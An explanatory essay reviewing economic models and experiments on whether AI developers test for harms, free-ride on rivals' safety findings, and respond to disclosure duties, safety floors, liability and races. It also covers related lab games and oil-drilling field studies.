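Buyers and regulators both read disclosures, and regulators can respond with fines and bans. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) examines whether a firm should look for a product's harms before release or leave that to the regulator.

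In the paper's model, a firm puts a fraction *p* of its resources into finding out how harmful its product is and the rest into developing it. Development succeeds with probability *F*(1 − *p*), so moving resources into the search makes the product less likely to exist. The paper's example of this competition for resources is the OpenAI team working on long-term risks, which never received the 20% of the company's computing power that OpenAI had promised it. The search reveals the harm with probability *p*, and the result becomes public immediately, as it would under a perfectly enforced duty to disclose.

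If the product succeeds, the firm earns a profit and consumers get a benefit minus the harm. The regulator can act only after release and cares only about consumers. If it knows the harm, it can ban the product, or allow it and fine the firm up to its whole profit. If it doesn't know the harm, it can investigate at a cost and may be able to ban the product without proof, but it can't impose a fine.

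Figueroa and colleagues first work out what would be best for society. The firm should search only if early knowledge of the harm is valuable enough to justify the lower chance of success. The more valuable the product, the less the firm should search. The regulator should investigate hardest when the product's total value is close to its expected harm, because an answer is then most likely to change the decision.

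The paper then looks for fines, powers to ban and investigation budgets that would lead the regulator to make the best decisions. Such rules exist, but under them the firm has no reason to search. To see why, suppose the product earns a profit of 1 and gives consumers a benefit of 1, so society should allow it if the harm is below 2.

- Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5. The average is 1.5, so the regulator should leave a product of unknown harm on the market, and the firm earns 1. If a search reveals a harm of 0.5, the firm earns 1 at most, and if it reveals 2.5, the regulator bans the product. Unless the regulator would have found out anyway, the search at least halves the firm's expected profit.
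- Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 0.5 or 5.5. The average is 3, so the regulator should ban a product of unknown harm. The firm now seems to have every reason to show that the harm is only 0.5. But the efficient fine then takes its entire profit, so it earns nothing either way. The fine has to be that high because the regulator ignores the firm's profit and would otherwise investigate too little.

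The second half of this result is more fragile than the first because the firm is only indifferent to searching. Even a slightly lower fine could give it a reason to search, as long as the regulator was unlikely to find the answer by itself.

To get the firm to search, the rules must let the regulator make some worse decisions. They can allow it to ban products without proof and keep fines low enough for a firm that proves its product acceptable to make money. Figueroa and colleagues calculate when this is worthwhile for a product with a total value of 2, half of which goes to consumers. If the expected harm is smaller than the benefit to consumers, no combination of these tools makes the firm search. If it is between 1.22 and 1.49, the firm would ideally put 34% to 40% of its resources into the search, but under the best available rules it puts in nothing, because inducing a search would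 distort the regulator's decisions too much. At 1.65 or more, inducing a search is worthwhile, and the firm puts in 38% to 46%, not far below the ideal.

A law that punishes developers for harms they report, but lets them sell systems nobody has examined, gives them good reason not to look for harms. A safety floor gives them reason to look, because they can't sell an unexamined system. But when firms in the model can sell a product only with evidence about its harm, they may search for that evidence more than is good for society, reducing useful innovation.

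The model fits some AI dangers better than others. It describes products that firms can't easily change once the harm is known, such as asbestos or tobacco, whereas AI developers can often retrain their systems. In the model, harm also stays unknown unless the firm or the regulator finds it. Figueroa and colleagues show that their main results hold even if there is a small chance that accidents, journalists or whistleblowers reveal the harm first. But a developer that expects users to discover a failure within days gains much less from not testing for it.

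### Two firms looking for the same harm

Figueroa and colleagues also model two firms competing for a market that only one can win. Each firm's score is the share of its resources that it puts into development, plus a random element. If both products succeed, the firm with the higher score wins the market. A finding by either firm becomes public and applies to both products, so the reuse share is 1.

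Each firm then searches less than a firm without competitors would, because resources spent on the search make it less likely to win and because it can free-ride on its rival, which may find the answer first. But with two firms searching, the chance that at least one succeeds can still be higher. The outcome depends on how much luck decides the winner, which the model measures by σ, the spread of the random element.

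| Role of luck (σ) | Each firm's resources spent on the search | Chance that at least one firm finds the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 18.1% | 32.9% |
| 1.50 | 26.9% | 46.6% |
| 1.75 | 29.2% | 49.9% |
| 2.00 | 30.8% | 52.1% |
| Single firm | 47.5% | 47.5% |

When luck plays little part, a firm that diverts even a few resources to searching for the harm is likely to lose the market, so neither firm searches. When luck matters more, each firm can search with less risk of losing the market, and somewhere between 1.50 and 1.75 the two together become more likely to find the harm than a single firm. Their combined search can even exceed what is best for society.

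These figures depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that a firm that wins the market earns two and a half times as much when its product's harm is known as when it is unknown. Under rules that make ignorance profitable, neither firm would search, however large the role of luck. The second is that any finding applies fully to both products, although test results carry over poorly between AI models. If a finding applied only to the finder's own product, the second firm's search would not help the first firm's customers, and competition for the market would still make each firm search less than a firm with no competitor would.

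Both firms also choose at the same time, so neither can wait for its rival's results before deciding how much to search.

### Why a rival may distrust a warning

A firm that sells to the public has reason to play down its product's dangers. An AI developer in a race may also be tempted to play up a danger, because convincing its rivals of it may get them to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, examines this problem. In its model, two laboratories each have a private system for detecting signs of a coming danger. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

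The paper describes a "hysteresis trap", in which both laboratories require too high a level of risk before they act because they fear losing their place in the race. Even convincing evidence then fails to produce joint action, and evidence that looks selected is even less likely to produce it. A laboratory may disclose only the most alarming part of what it knows to make a warning seem more severe, but a rival that suspects this will trust the warning less.

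A hypothetical example shows how much selective reporting can matter. Suppose a rival thinks a new kind of system has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous system fails any given test 60% of the time, and a harmless one fails it 10% of the time. If the leader announces a single test in advance and the system fails it, the rival should raise its estimate from 20% to 60%. Now suppose the leader runs ten such independent tests and reports only that the system failed at least one. A harmless system would fail at least one of the ten 65% of the time, so the rival should raise its estimate only to 28%.

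A duty to publish every result, including the clean ones, would help because the rival could see whether the system had failed one of its ten tests or six of them. Such a duty stops firms in a product market from hiding bad news, and between rivals it also stops them from exaggerating it. However, a laboratory could still choose tests that it expects to produce alarming results.

The ICML paper also finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. A follower that has cut its testing because it can read the leader's findings may therefore lose the absorptive capacity it needs to judge whether the leader's next warning is sincere.

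A limited disaster would be harder to dismiss than a test result, but it might not slow the race either. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, such a disaster makes developers expect a catastrophe to be worse, but it does not reduce the advantage of releasing first. Developers with certain beliefs about themselves and their rivals respond by racing faster. The disaster has a decisive effect only if it leads to measures that change what winning is worth, such as new liability rules or agreements to share exceptional profits.

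Even knowing that a rival has stopped can have mixed effects. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a model in which faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting to stop until it has proof that its rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, a little more transparency can therefore keep both firms from stopping early. Much faster detection removes this problem because neither firm can gain much by continuing in secret.

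### Knowledge of capabilities and knowledge of hazards

A developer can use information about how far ahead a rival is to judge how hard it must race, and information about how the rival's system fails to decide what to test or repair. Because the uses differ, research on one kind of information doesn't settle the effects of sharing the other.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study knowledge of capabilities. Two countries race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a given level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which it subtracts from its capability to get its performance. The winner deploys the technology, which works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise, a disaster hits both countries. A country with a given lead in performance wins with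 probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. Decisiveness tends to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high once the remaining steps are clear.

Publishing capabilities can raise or lower safety, depending on how far apart countries learn they are. If the gap is large, they compete less, because the weaker one has little chance and the stronger one can be careful without losing its lead. If the gap is small, they cut safety to get ahead. Consider an extreme case in which the better performer always wins and "enmity" is 0.9, meaning that a country would be almost as unhappy with a rival's safe victory as with a disaster. The leader's safety level is then the capability gap divided by 0.9, capped at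 100%. A gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 50%, and a gap of 0.09 gives only 10%.

If each country knows only its own capability, the danger comes mainly from weak countries that cut safety and then win. Making capabilities public reduces that danger but adds the danger of a close race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) found that, between bitter rivals, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that this model assumed the better performer always wins. In their main numerical example, public knowledge is more dangerous only if *m* is above about 6. An earlier version of their paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had already limited the 2016 result to highly decisive races. The safest case is when countries don't even know their own capabilities, which no disclosure law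 could bring about.

The historical cases in the paper illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proof, and the United States built its own quickly because it believed it was behind. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Proof of the true numbers might have slowed the American program. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. These examples show how information can change the pace of a race, but they are weaker evidence about safety work.

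In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but AI followers release systems too. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also consider races in which the loser's safety level affects the risk. Everyone then chooses a lower safety level, because each competitor bears all the performance lost to its own caution but controls only part of the danger. If both countries' safety levels matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither country knows any capabilities, the safety level falls by 45%, provided that it started below the maximum. This is the free-riding problem again, and it arises without any sharing of safety findings.

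Knowing a rival's position also differs from being able to use its research. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, countries can see each other's capabilities but can't copy them, so close rivals still have something to race for, unlike the laboratories in Gan's model that publish all their capability findings.

One document can reveal several of these things. If the leader reports that its model can break into well-defended computer networks, followers learn about a hazard and also about how capable the leader's system is. If the race is close and decisive, learning about the capability could lead them to cut the testing that the hazard should have encouraged. A disclosure law can partly separate the two kinds of information, for example by requiring developers to send capability scores to a regulator in confidence and to share failure modes, test methods and fixes with other developers.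 Customers and outside researchers would then know less about what the system can do, and the regulator would have to be competent enough to act on the scores itself.

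## Developers who build on another firm's model

The followers discussed so far build their own systems and compete with the leader, but many developers are the leader's customers. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* gives the example of a company that adapts a model such as GPT or Claude to summarise doctors' notes. The company gets the leader's safety training as part of the model and adds its own safety work, such as clinical validation and error monitoring. Two papers model this relationship and reach conflicting conclusions about what happens when a regulator sets a safety floor for the customer.

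### How a weak floor can lower safety

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which came out in 2025 and later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari model a "generalist" that makes a general-purpose model and a "specialist" that adapts it for one market. Events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for one firm, for both or for neither.
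2. The firms agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist decides how much to invest in safety and performance.
4. The specialist sees the result and adds to it.
5. The finished product earns revenue, which the firms split as agreed.

Either firm can pull out, in which case neither earns anything.

The first version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* includes a case with safety alone that is simple enough to work out by hand. A product with a safety level of *β*₁ earns revenue of *β*₁. The generalist brings safety from zero to *β*₀, the specialist brings it from there to *β*₁, and each firm's cost is the square of what it adds. If the generalist's share of the revenue is *δ*, the profits are

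generalist: *δβ*₁ − *β*₀²

specialist: (1 − *δ*)*β*₁ − (*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

If the firms split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because beyond that point more safety costs a firm more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety is then 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the specialist's product. The product already passes, at 0.50, but the floor changes what happens if the generalist does no safety work. Without the floor, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the generalist would lose half of its revenue. With the floor, the specialist must add 0.49 to sell the product, and it does so because it still makes a profit of 0.005. The generalist therefore saves 0.0625 by doing no safety work and loses only 0.005 in revenue. It stops working on safety, and the product ends up at 0.49 instead of 0.50.

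The drop is small because the floor is close to the old level. A floor of 0.38 would lower safety to 0.38. With a floor below 0.375, the generalist would lose more revenue than it saved, so it would act as before. The table applies the paper's formulas to several floors, with the revenue still split equally.

| Floor on generalist | Floor on specialist | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
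|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Here the leader relies on the follower's safety work, much as Ann left Bob to pay in Varian's example, whereas the usual worry is that the follower will rely on the leader's. The leader can do this because it moves first and the floor guarantees that the follower will make up the difference. The leader's income also depends on how safe the finished product is, no matter which firm made it safe. Fast Company Middle East compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who may then relax their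 own checks.

### Which floors avoid the problem

In this model, a safety floor on the generalist alone never makes the product less safe. The specialist adds its usual 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives, so any extra safety work by the generalist makes the product safer.

A floor on the specialist that is higher than the unregulated level can't backfire either, if both firms stay in business. In the fifth row of the table, however, the specialist does most of the work and makes no profit, so any cost that the model leaves out could drive it out of the market. Floors of 0.50 and 1.00 on the two firms give the same final safety and leave both better off than without regulation.

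The firms could have chosen those levels themselves and earned more, but neither can trust the other to follow through. Once the generalist had done its 0.50, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.50. The generalist expects this and does less too. The two floors make both promises credible, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

Regulating both firms isn't enough if the generalist's floor is too low. With a floor of 0.49 on the specialist and 0.10 on the generalist, the generalist would cut its work to 0.10 and the product would still end up at 0.49. To prevent this, the generalist's floor has to be about 0.24, almost what it would have done anyway.

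### Why bargaining over revenue doesn't help

The firms could respond to the 0.49 safety floor by changing how they split the revenue. If they aim for the highest combined profit, the generalist gets about 88% of the revenue. The specialist is then so close to quitting that the generalist still has to contribute 0.245 of the safety to keep it in business. If they aim for equal profits, the generalist gets about a quarter of the revenue and does no safety work, and each firm earns 0.125 instead of 0.1875. Safety is 0.49 in both cases.

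So the weak floor can hurt both firms as well as the public, and the firms can't fix this by bargaining, because their agreement covers only how they share revenue. It doesn't oblige the generalist to do any particular amount of safety work, and once the shares are fixed, the generalist chooses the amount that earns it the most.

The problem also arises with other numbers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* simulates 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares in a version with both safety and performance, and finds floors that backfire under each of three bargaining rules. It also proves that, when costs are quadratic as they are here, some weak floor on the specialist will backfire whenever both firms would otherwise have invested in both safety and performance. In the paper's main illustration, one generalist supplies three specialists, which might work in healthcare,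 law and finance. A single floor on all three specialists lowers safety in all three markets, while a floor on the generalist alone raises it slightly in each. Floors on both the generalist and the specialists keep that gain and bring the least safe product up to the standard.

The proof doesn't establish how common such floors are in practice. The paper's model measures safety with a single number, and work by either firm counts equally towards it. In reality, a specialist may be unable to find weaknesses inherited from the base model, so a safety level of 0.49 reached by the specialist alone could be worse than the same level reached by both firms. Adapting a base model can also undo some of its safety training, which the paper acknowledges but leaves out of its analysis.

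### When customers pay for a safer model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models one provider that sells access to its AI system to several competing companies. The provider first decides how much safety work to do. Each customer then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety work to add, and competes with the other customers for sales. Only the customers face fines or lose reputation after an accident, but the provider still benefits from preventing accidents because it can charge more for a safer system.

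Each customer aims for the level of protection that is most profitable for it and adds whatever protection the provider hasn't already supplied, like the follower in the earlier model of reusable findings. If the provider does more, each customer does that much less, so total protection stays the same until the provider's work alone exceeds the customer's target.

Competition among the customers raises their safety targets above the level that would maximise the industry's profits. A customer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, and it ignores their losses. If five companies sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, the paper's formulas give a target about 1.9 times the level that would maximise their combined profits. The companies are not necessarily too safe, because the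 industry's profits leave out much of the harm to the public. Adding competitors does not always help, because each customer then has less profit to protect and lowers its target, although the provider also gains more customers to charge for its safety work.

The provider may do too little safety work, even from the industry's point of view, because it receives only part of what that work is worth to its customers. Suppose it has ten customers, each wanting 8 units of protection, and a unit of safety data costs everyone the same. General training only partly fits each customer's task, so *n* units of the provider's data are worth √*n* units of a customer's own. The industry's total cost is lowest when the provider produces 25 units, worth 5 to each customer. But if the provider gets half of the gain through a flat fee, it produces only 6.25, worth 2.5 to each. Each customer then adds 5.5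 units instead of 3. Together the customers produce 25 more units and the provider produces 18.75 fewer, so the industry wastes 6.25 units on duplicated work, and the products are no safer.

The ten customers would gain from jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately and would benefit from any improvement the others paid for. One-to-one contracts don't prevent this free-riding among followers.

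### Floors, audits, fines and subsidies

No floor backfires in this model. In the example, a floor of 7 on the customers' protection changes nothing because they already reach 8. A floor of 10 requires each customer to add 7.5 units to the 2.5 it inherits, while the provider does as much as before. In other cases, a floor on the customers leads the provider to do more.

Auditing the provider never lowers safety either, but it may not raise it. If auditors made the provider in the example produce 25 units, each customer would cut its own work to 3 and protection would stay at 8. The audit would save the industry money, but it would make the products safer only if it required more than 64 units, since √64 is 8. In the model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, by contrast, any extra work by the generalist makes the product safer, because the specialist adds a fixed amount instead of working towards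 a target.

Higher fines for accidents increase safety work but reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety and profits at public expense. To raise safety, they should go to the customers if the customers still do some safety work themselves, and otherwise to the provider. A subsidy to the provider could also correct the shortfall in the example, and the government could recover some of the cost by taxing the firms that benefit.

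If a model provider and its customer can negotiate both the fee and how much safety work the customer will do, shifting existing liability from the customer to the provider changes only the fee. The provider charges more to cover its new risk, and safety and profits stay the same. Adding new liability usually makes products safer. But if safety work can prevent only a small part of the damage, the new liability may reduce profits so much that the firms invest less.

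These results assume perfect enforcement, similar customers and an AI system that doesn't enable any of them to drive the others out of business. They also cover only fairly minor errors that become steadily rarer with more safety data, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice. They offer little guidance on catastrophic risks.

### What a contract can and can't fix

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* attributes the disagreement to the other paper's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems to matter most. In the backfiring model, the firms fix their shares before the generalist does any work, so the specialist can't pay less for a less safe model. In the second model, they negotiate afterwards, so a generalist that leaves more work to its customers has a less valuable product to sell and gets a lower fee.

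If only this feature of the earlier example changes, the floor no longer backfires. Suppose the firms agree on a flat fee after the generalist has finished, and the fee gives the generalist half of the gain. The specialist now keeps all the extra revenue from its own work, so it adds 0.50. The generalist adds 0.25 and earns 0.1875. If the generalist did nothing under a floor of 0.70, the specialist would have to add the full 0.70 itself. The gain to share would then be only 0.21, and the generalist would earn 0.105. The generalist therefore keeps adding 0.25, and the product stays at 0.75.

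This works only if customers can tell how safe the model is before they agree on a fee. If they can't, a provider that cuts its safety work can charge as much as one that doesn't. A duty to disclose test results to customers could therefore increase the leader's testing. The results would also be more useful to customers than to rival developers because they describe the model the customers will use, at least until the customers adapt it. A report that went only to a regulator would not help customers negotiate.

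Firms could go further and write the provider's safety work into the contract, with a penalty for falling short. That would prevent the backfiring even if they had fixed their revenue shares in advance. But they would have to define and measure safety well enough to enforce the contract, which is difficult for failures that nobody has discovered yet.

Rival developers usually have no such contract, so a leading developer isn't paid when its published findings help a rival. Companies that build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, don't pay the developer for its safety work either. Payments from customers or rivals also don't reflect most of the benefit that safety work brings to outsiders who might otherwise be harmed.

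## Laboratory experiments on following and free-riding

The models described so far assume that firms make whichever choice pays best. Economists have tested similar predictions by paying students to play simplified games in which they choose after seeing what someone else gave or learned. These experiments can show whether followers do less because a leader has done more, although they aren't about AI.

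### Leaving the cost to the second mover

In Varian's model of public goods, the person who contributes first can sometimes give nothing and leave the second to fund the good. Gächter and colleagues tested this with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. In each round, each student had 17 tokens and could keep them, for 50 points each, or put them into an account shared with a partner. Each token in the account earned points for both partners, but each additional token earned less than the one before. One partner, the "high-return" student, always earned more from the account than the other. The students played 15 rounds with changing, anonymous partners and earned £12.69 on average.

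In one version of the experiment, a selfish student with a high return would contribute 15 tokens if contributing alone, and a selfish student with a low return would contribute 6. A second version widened the gap, so that the low-return student would contribute only 2 alone. The high-return student then does better by making the whole contribution than by relying on the partner.

| Gap in returns | Who goes first | Predicted tokens (first, second) | Average tokens (first, second) |
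|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | High-return student | 0, 6 | 7.7, 2.5 |
| Moderate | Low-return student | 0, 15 | 4.0, 9.4 |
| Large | Low-return student | 0, 15 | 4.2, 10.2 |
| Large | High-return student | 15, 0 | 13.1, 1.0 |

In the top row, theory predicts that the first mover will leave all the contributing to the second, but first movers gave three times as much as their partners. Only 7% of these games ended exactly as predicted. As Varian predicted, though, pairs contributed less in total when the high-return student went first (10.2 tokens) than when both chose at once (14.3). Pairs would have earned the most by contributing about 22 tokens, so they under-invested either way.

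First movers had good reason to give something, because second movers often refused to make up the difference. When the gap was moderate and the low-return student went first, second movers gave less than was in their own interest in 49% of games. This punishment mostly followed first contributions of 0 to 2 tokens, and it became more common as students gained experience. It also eliminated the advantage of going first. High-return students averaged 1,203 points when they went first and 1,289 when both students chose at once, although theory predicted 1,340 and 1,150.

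The bottom row is closest to the usual worry about AI developers, that the leader does the work and the follower relies on it. The prediction for this case was nearly right. Low-return students gave 4.2 tokens when they went first and risked punishment, but only 1.0 when they went second. Because the follower moves last, it isn't restrained by the fear of retaliation that can keep a leader from shirking. The leader can therefore get help only if the follower is generous, and few followers were.

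With the large gap, both kinds of student earned more by going second. Gächter and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nosenzo and Sefton in which players chose when to move. Most pairs ended up moving at the same time, because both wanted to go second or neither would commit early. Developers who expect to benefit from each other's findings might hold back in the same way.

### When only the larger contribution counts

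People's tolerance of free-riding seems to depend on whether they could have shared the cost. Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, had 126 economics students at the University of Wisconsin buy units of a public good at 10 cents each, over 14 rounds with changing partners. In two of the three games, one student bought first and the other responded. Theory predicts that in both of these games the first student buys nothing and earns $1.14, while the second buys 8 units and earns 35 cents.

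In one of these games, the two purchases added up. First movers bought 3.1 units on average and second movers 4.0, and only 17% of games in the last five rounds ended as predicted. In the other, called the best-shot game, only the larger purchase counted. By the last five rounds, 61% of best-shot games ended as predicted, and first movers were buying 1.5 units and second movers 6.1.

When the first mover buys nothing, a second mover who also buys nothing gives up 35 cents to cost the first mover $1.14. Students did this 31% of the time when the players' purchases were added together, but only 11% of the time in the best-shot game, where only the larger purchase counts. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that a selfish move offends people more when the first mover had a fair alternative. The best-shot game has no good way to share the cost, because splitting the purchase wastes the smaller part.

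Safety tests resemble the best-shot game when their findings are fully reusable, so free-riding on such tests may provoke less retaliation than free-riding on work that developers could divide, such as looking for different failure modes. But in both games, each player benefits from what the other buys. If findings pass only from leader to follower, the follower can't punish the leader by testing less, because the leader wouldn't have benefited from the follower's tests.

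A fixed target may make it easier for people to share work. In *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-level Public Goods*, two players received a public good only if their combined contributions reached a threshold. They provided the good more often, and earned more, when they contributed in turn rather than at the same time, even though second movers often punished partners who had given less than half of the threshold. Adding a second, higher threshold increased contributions but lowered earnings. A safety floor that developers could meet with pooled findings would give them a similar common target, but in the experiment, missing the target harmed no one outside the pair.

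### When a leader's choice reveals what it knows

A leader may know better than its followers whether a danger is worth testing for. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) studied how followers respond to a leader with private knowledge. In each of 18 rounds, 192 Nottingham students, in pairs, chose between keeping 40 pence and contributing it. A contribution paid each member of the pair 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability, and the leader always knew the amount.

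The conflict arises at the middle value, where a student who contributes gives up 40 pence to get 30 back, but the pair gets 60. If the follower doesn't know the value and can't see the leader's choice, a selfish leader keeps the money. If the follower can see the leader contribute, the follower can infer that the value is 30 or 60 pence. That averages 45, which is more than the 40 pence the follower would keep. So the follower contributes too, and the leader ends up with 60 pence (30 from each contribution) instead of 40.

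The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Followers who had to guess the value copied 81% of the contributions they saw and 92% of the refusals. The table shows how often students contributed when the value was 30 pence.

| What the follower knows | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the value nor the leader's choice | 15% | 29% |
| Only the leader's choice | 75% | 64% |
| Only the value | 16% | 27% |
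| Both | 27% | 9% |

Seeing the leader's choice raised total contributions by about half when followers didn't know the value of contributing, but made no significant difference when they did. A third of followers who knew the value still repaid a leader's contribution with one of their own, too few to make leading profitable.

Full knowledge thus reduced followers' contributions when their private interest conflicted with the pair's. Disclosing detailed safety findings could similarly discourage testing. Seeing a leader spend money on a danger may convince followers that they should test for it themselves, but detailed findings might show them that the test is worthwhile for society and not for them. However, hiding the value did not significantly raise the pairs' earnings. The experiment also leaves out reuse, since one student's contribution never made another's less useful.

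The leader's signal also worked because it was expensive. Rivals that would distrust a warning alone therefore have more reason to believe a developer that also spends heavily on testing its own system for the danger. Potters and colleagues caution that their game was unusually favourable to signalling, because it had a single predicted outcome that was both efficient and equal. They contrast it with Meidinger and Villeval's more complicated game, in which the theory performed less well.

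### Learning from someone else's trials

*Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) is closer to safety testing than the contribution games are, because the public good its players produce is information rather than money. The 100 participants, recruited from the student pool at the University of New South Wales, played in groups of two or three. Each player could switch at any moment between a safe option, which paid 10 points a second, and a risky one. The risky option had a 50% chance of being good, in which case it paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds. Otherwise it never paid. The game ended at a random time, after two minutes on average.

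Players could always see what the others in their group chose and won. In half of the groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or bad for everyone, so one player's trials informed the rest and the reuse share was effectively 1. In the other half, each player's risky option was good or bad independently, so players learned nothing about their own option by watching the others.

The game makes it possible to separate sensible saving from under-investment. After *T* seconds of trials without a win, the chance that the option is good has fallen to

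1 / (1 + exp(*T*/100))

A player learning alone should stop after about 119 seconds, when the chance is 23%. Two players who share what they learn would earn the most by continuing until the chance is 10%, which takes 216 seconds between them, or 108 each. Self-interested players who share what they learn stop after 119 seconds between them, or about 60 each if they divide the work equally. The reduction from 119 seconds per player to 108 therefore saves duplicate work, but the further reduction to 60 is under-investment.

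| | Pairs, separate odds | Pairs, shared odds | Threes, separate odds | Threes, shared odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent trying the risky option | 82% | 59% | 84% | 54% |
| Same, where free-riding is tempting | 78% | 51% | 78% | 51% |
| Time with exactly one player trying | 20% | 63% | 8% | 50% |
| Average points | 1,031 | 1,236 | 981 | 1,420 |

Groups that share results learn faster that an option is probably bad, so the drop in the first row is not in itself evidence of under-investment. Hoelzemann and Klein calculate that pairs who kept trying the risky option until their shared estimate fell to 23% would have spent 61% of the time on it in these games, almost the same as the observed 59%.

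The second row compares players who are about equally pessimistic, with estimates between 23% and roughly 35%. In this range, trying is still worthwhile, but each player would prefer the other to do it. Players who could learn from others tried about a third less than those who couldn't, and left the work to a lone pioneer much more often. The players also switched repeatedly between the two options, which is consistent with taking turns.

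Some of this reduction may not have been deliberate free-riding. Players who could learn from their partners' results also held back while the odds were still good enough to make the risky option the best choice whatever anyone else did. In that range, pairs spent 68% of their time on the risky option, compared with 90% when partners' results were useless. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that people meant to cut back later and misjudged when. After allowing for this general caution, they find evidence of strategic free-riding in pairs but not in groups of three.

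Players also kept trying after the point at which, in theory, they should have stopped. Once the estimate was below 23%, pairs with shared odds still spent about half their time trying. Pairs with separate odds tried even more, so the extra trials probably came from misreading the odds rather than from generosity. For pairs with shared odds, the extra trials were useful as long as the estimate stayed above 10%.

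*Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016), an earlier experiment, also let players learn from their own draws or a partner's. It made the roles clearer by giving one of the two players less to lose from trying first. But the players didn't know the initial odds, so their choices could also reflect private guesses or a dislike of unknown risks. Hoelzemann and Klein avoided that problem by telling everyone the chance was 50%.

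Players who could watch others experimented less but earned more. Average earnings were 20% higher in pairs and 45% higher in groups of three, though the result for pairs is statistically weaker. Free-riding therefore offset only part of the benefit of shared information.

### From students to AI developers

A company's board is less likely than a student to sacrifice money to punish unfairness. Andreoni and colleagues cite bargaining experiments in which raising the stakes to $100 made little difference at first, but experienced players became less willing to reject unfair offers when the stakes were high. A developer that punished a rival by leaving its own system untested would also face liability for any accident. So the punishment that kept first movers from free-riding in the laboratory is probably weaker between firms.

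Gächter, Andreoni, Potters and their colleagues changed the students' partners from round to round to keep reputations from forming. AI developers meet the same few rivals repeatedly, so they can retaliate against a firm that never contributes by withholding their next findings from it. They can also negotiate and sign contracts, which the students could not. These options could support more sharing than the experiments suggest, if developers can see who is contributing.

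The lack of competition is a more serious omission. No player in these games lost customers because another had learned something, so the games don't measure how much a leader would cut its testing to protect its business. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* puts players in a race, but its result concerns the pressure to catch up, not the temptation to rely on a rival's findings.

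The reduction that Hoelzemann and Klein measured requires only a preference for letting someone else bear the cost, not spite or a sense of fairness. Companies clearly have that preference too. But the players knew that a partner's results applied to them fully or not at all, whereas a developer has to judge how far another model's results apply to its own. The players also risked only their own earnings. A developer that waits for someone else to find a failure may put the public at risk, because it may already have released its system.

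## Field studies of oil exploration and drug trials

Oil companies and drug makers face much the same choice as the students in the experiments, but with millions of dollars at stake. Both pay for tests whose results are useful to competitors, and both have worked under laws that make some results public. Neither industry exactly matches AI safety testing, because an oil company that doesn't drill harms nobody and a drug company can't sell a new drug without trials. But the records of wells and trials show what real firms did when they could learn from one another.

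### Waiting for a neighbour to drill

An exploration well tests whether an area holds enough oil or gas to be worth extracting. Deposits tend to cluster, so one company's well also provides evidence about its neighbours' land. In *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, Hendricks and Porter (1996) examined 2,255 leases that the US government sold between 1954 and 1979 in undrilled waters off Texas and Louisiana. Each lease covered a tract of about 5,000 acres. A company that hadn't begun exploring its tract within five years lost it.

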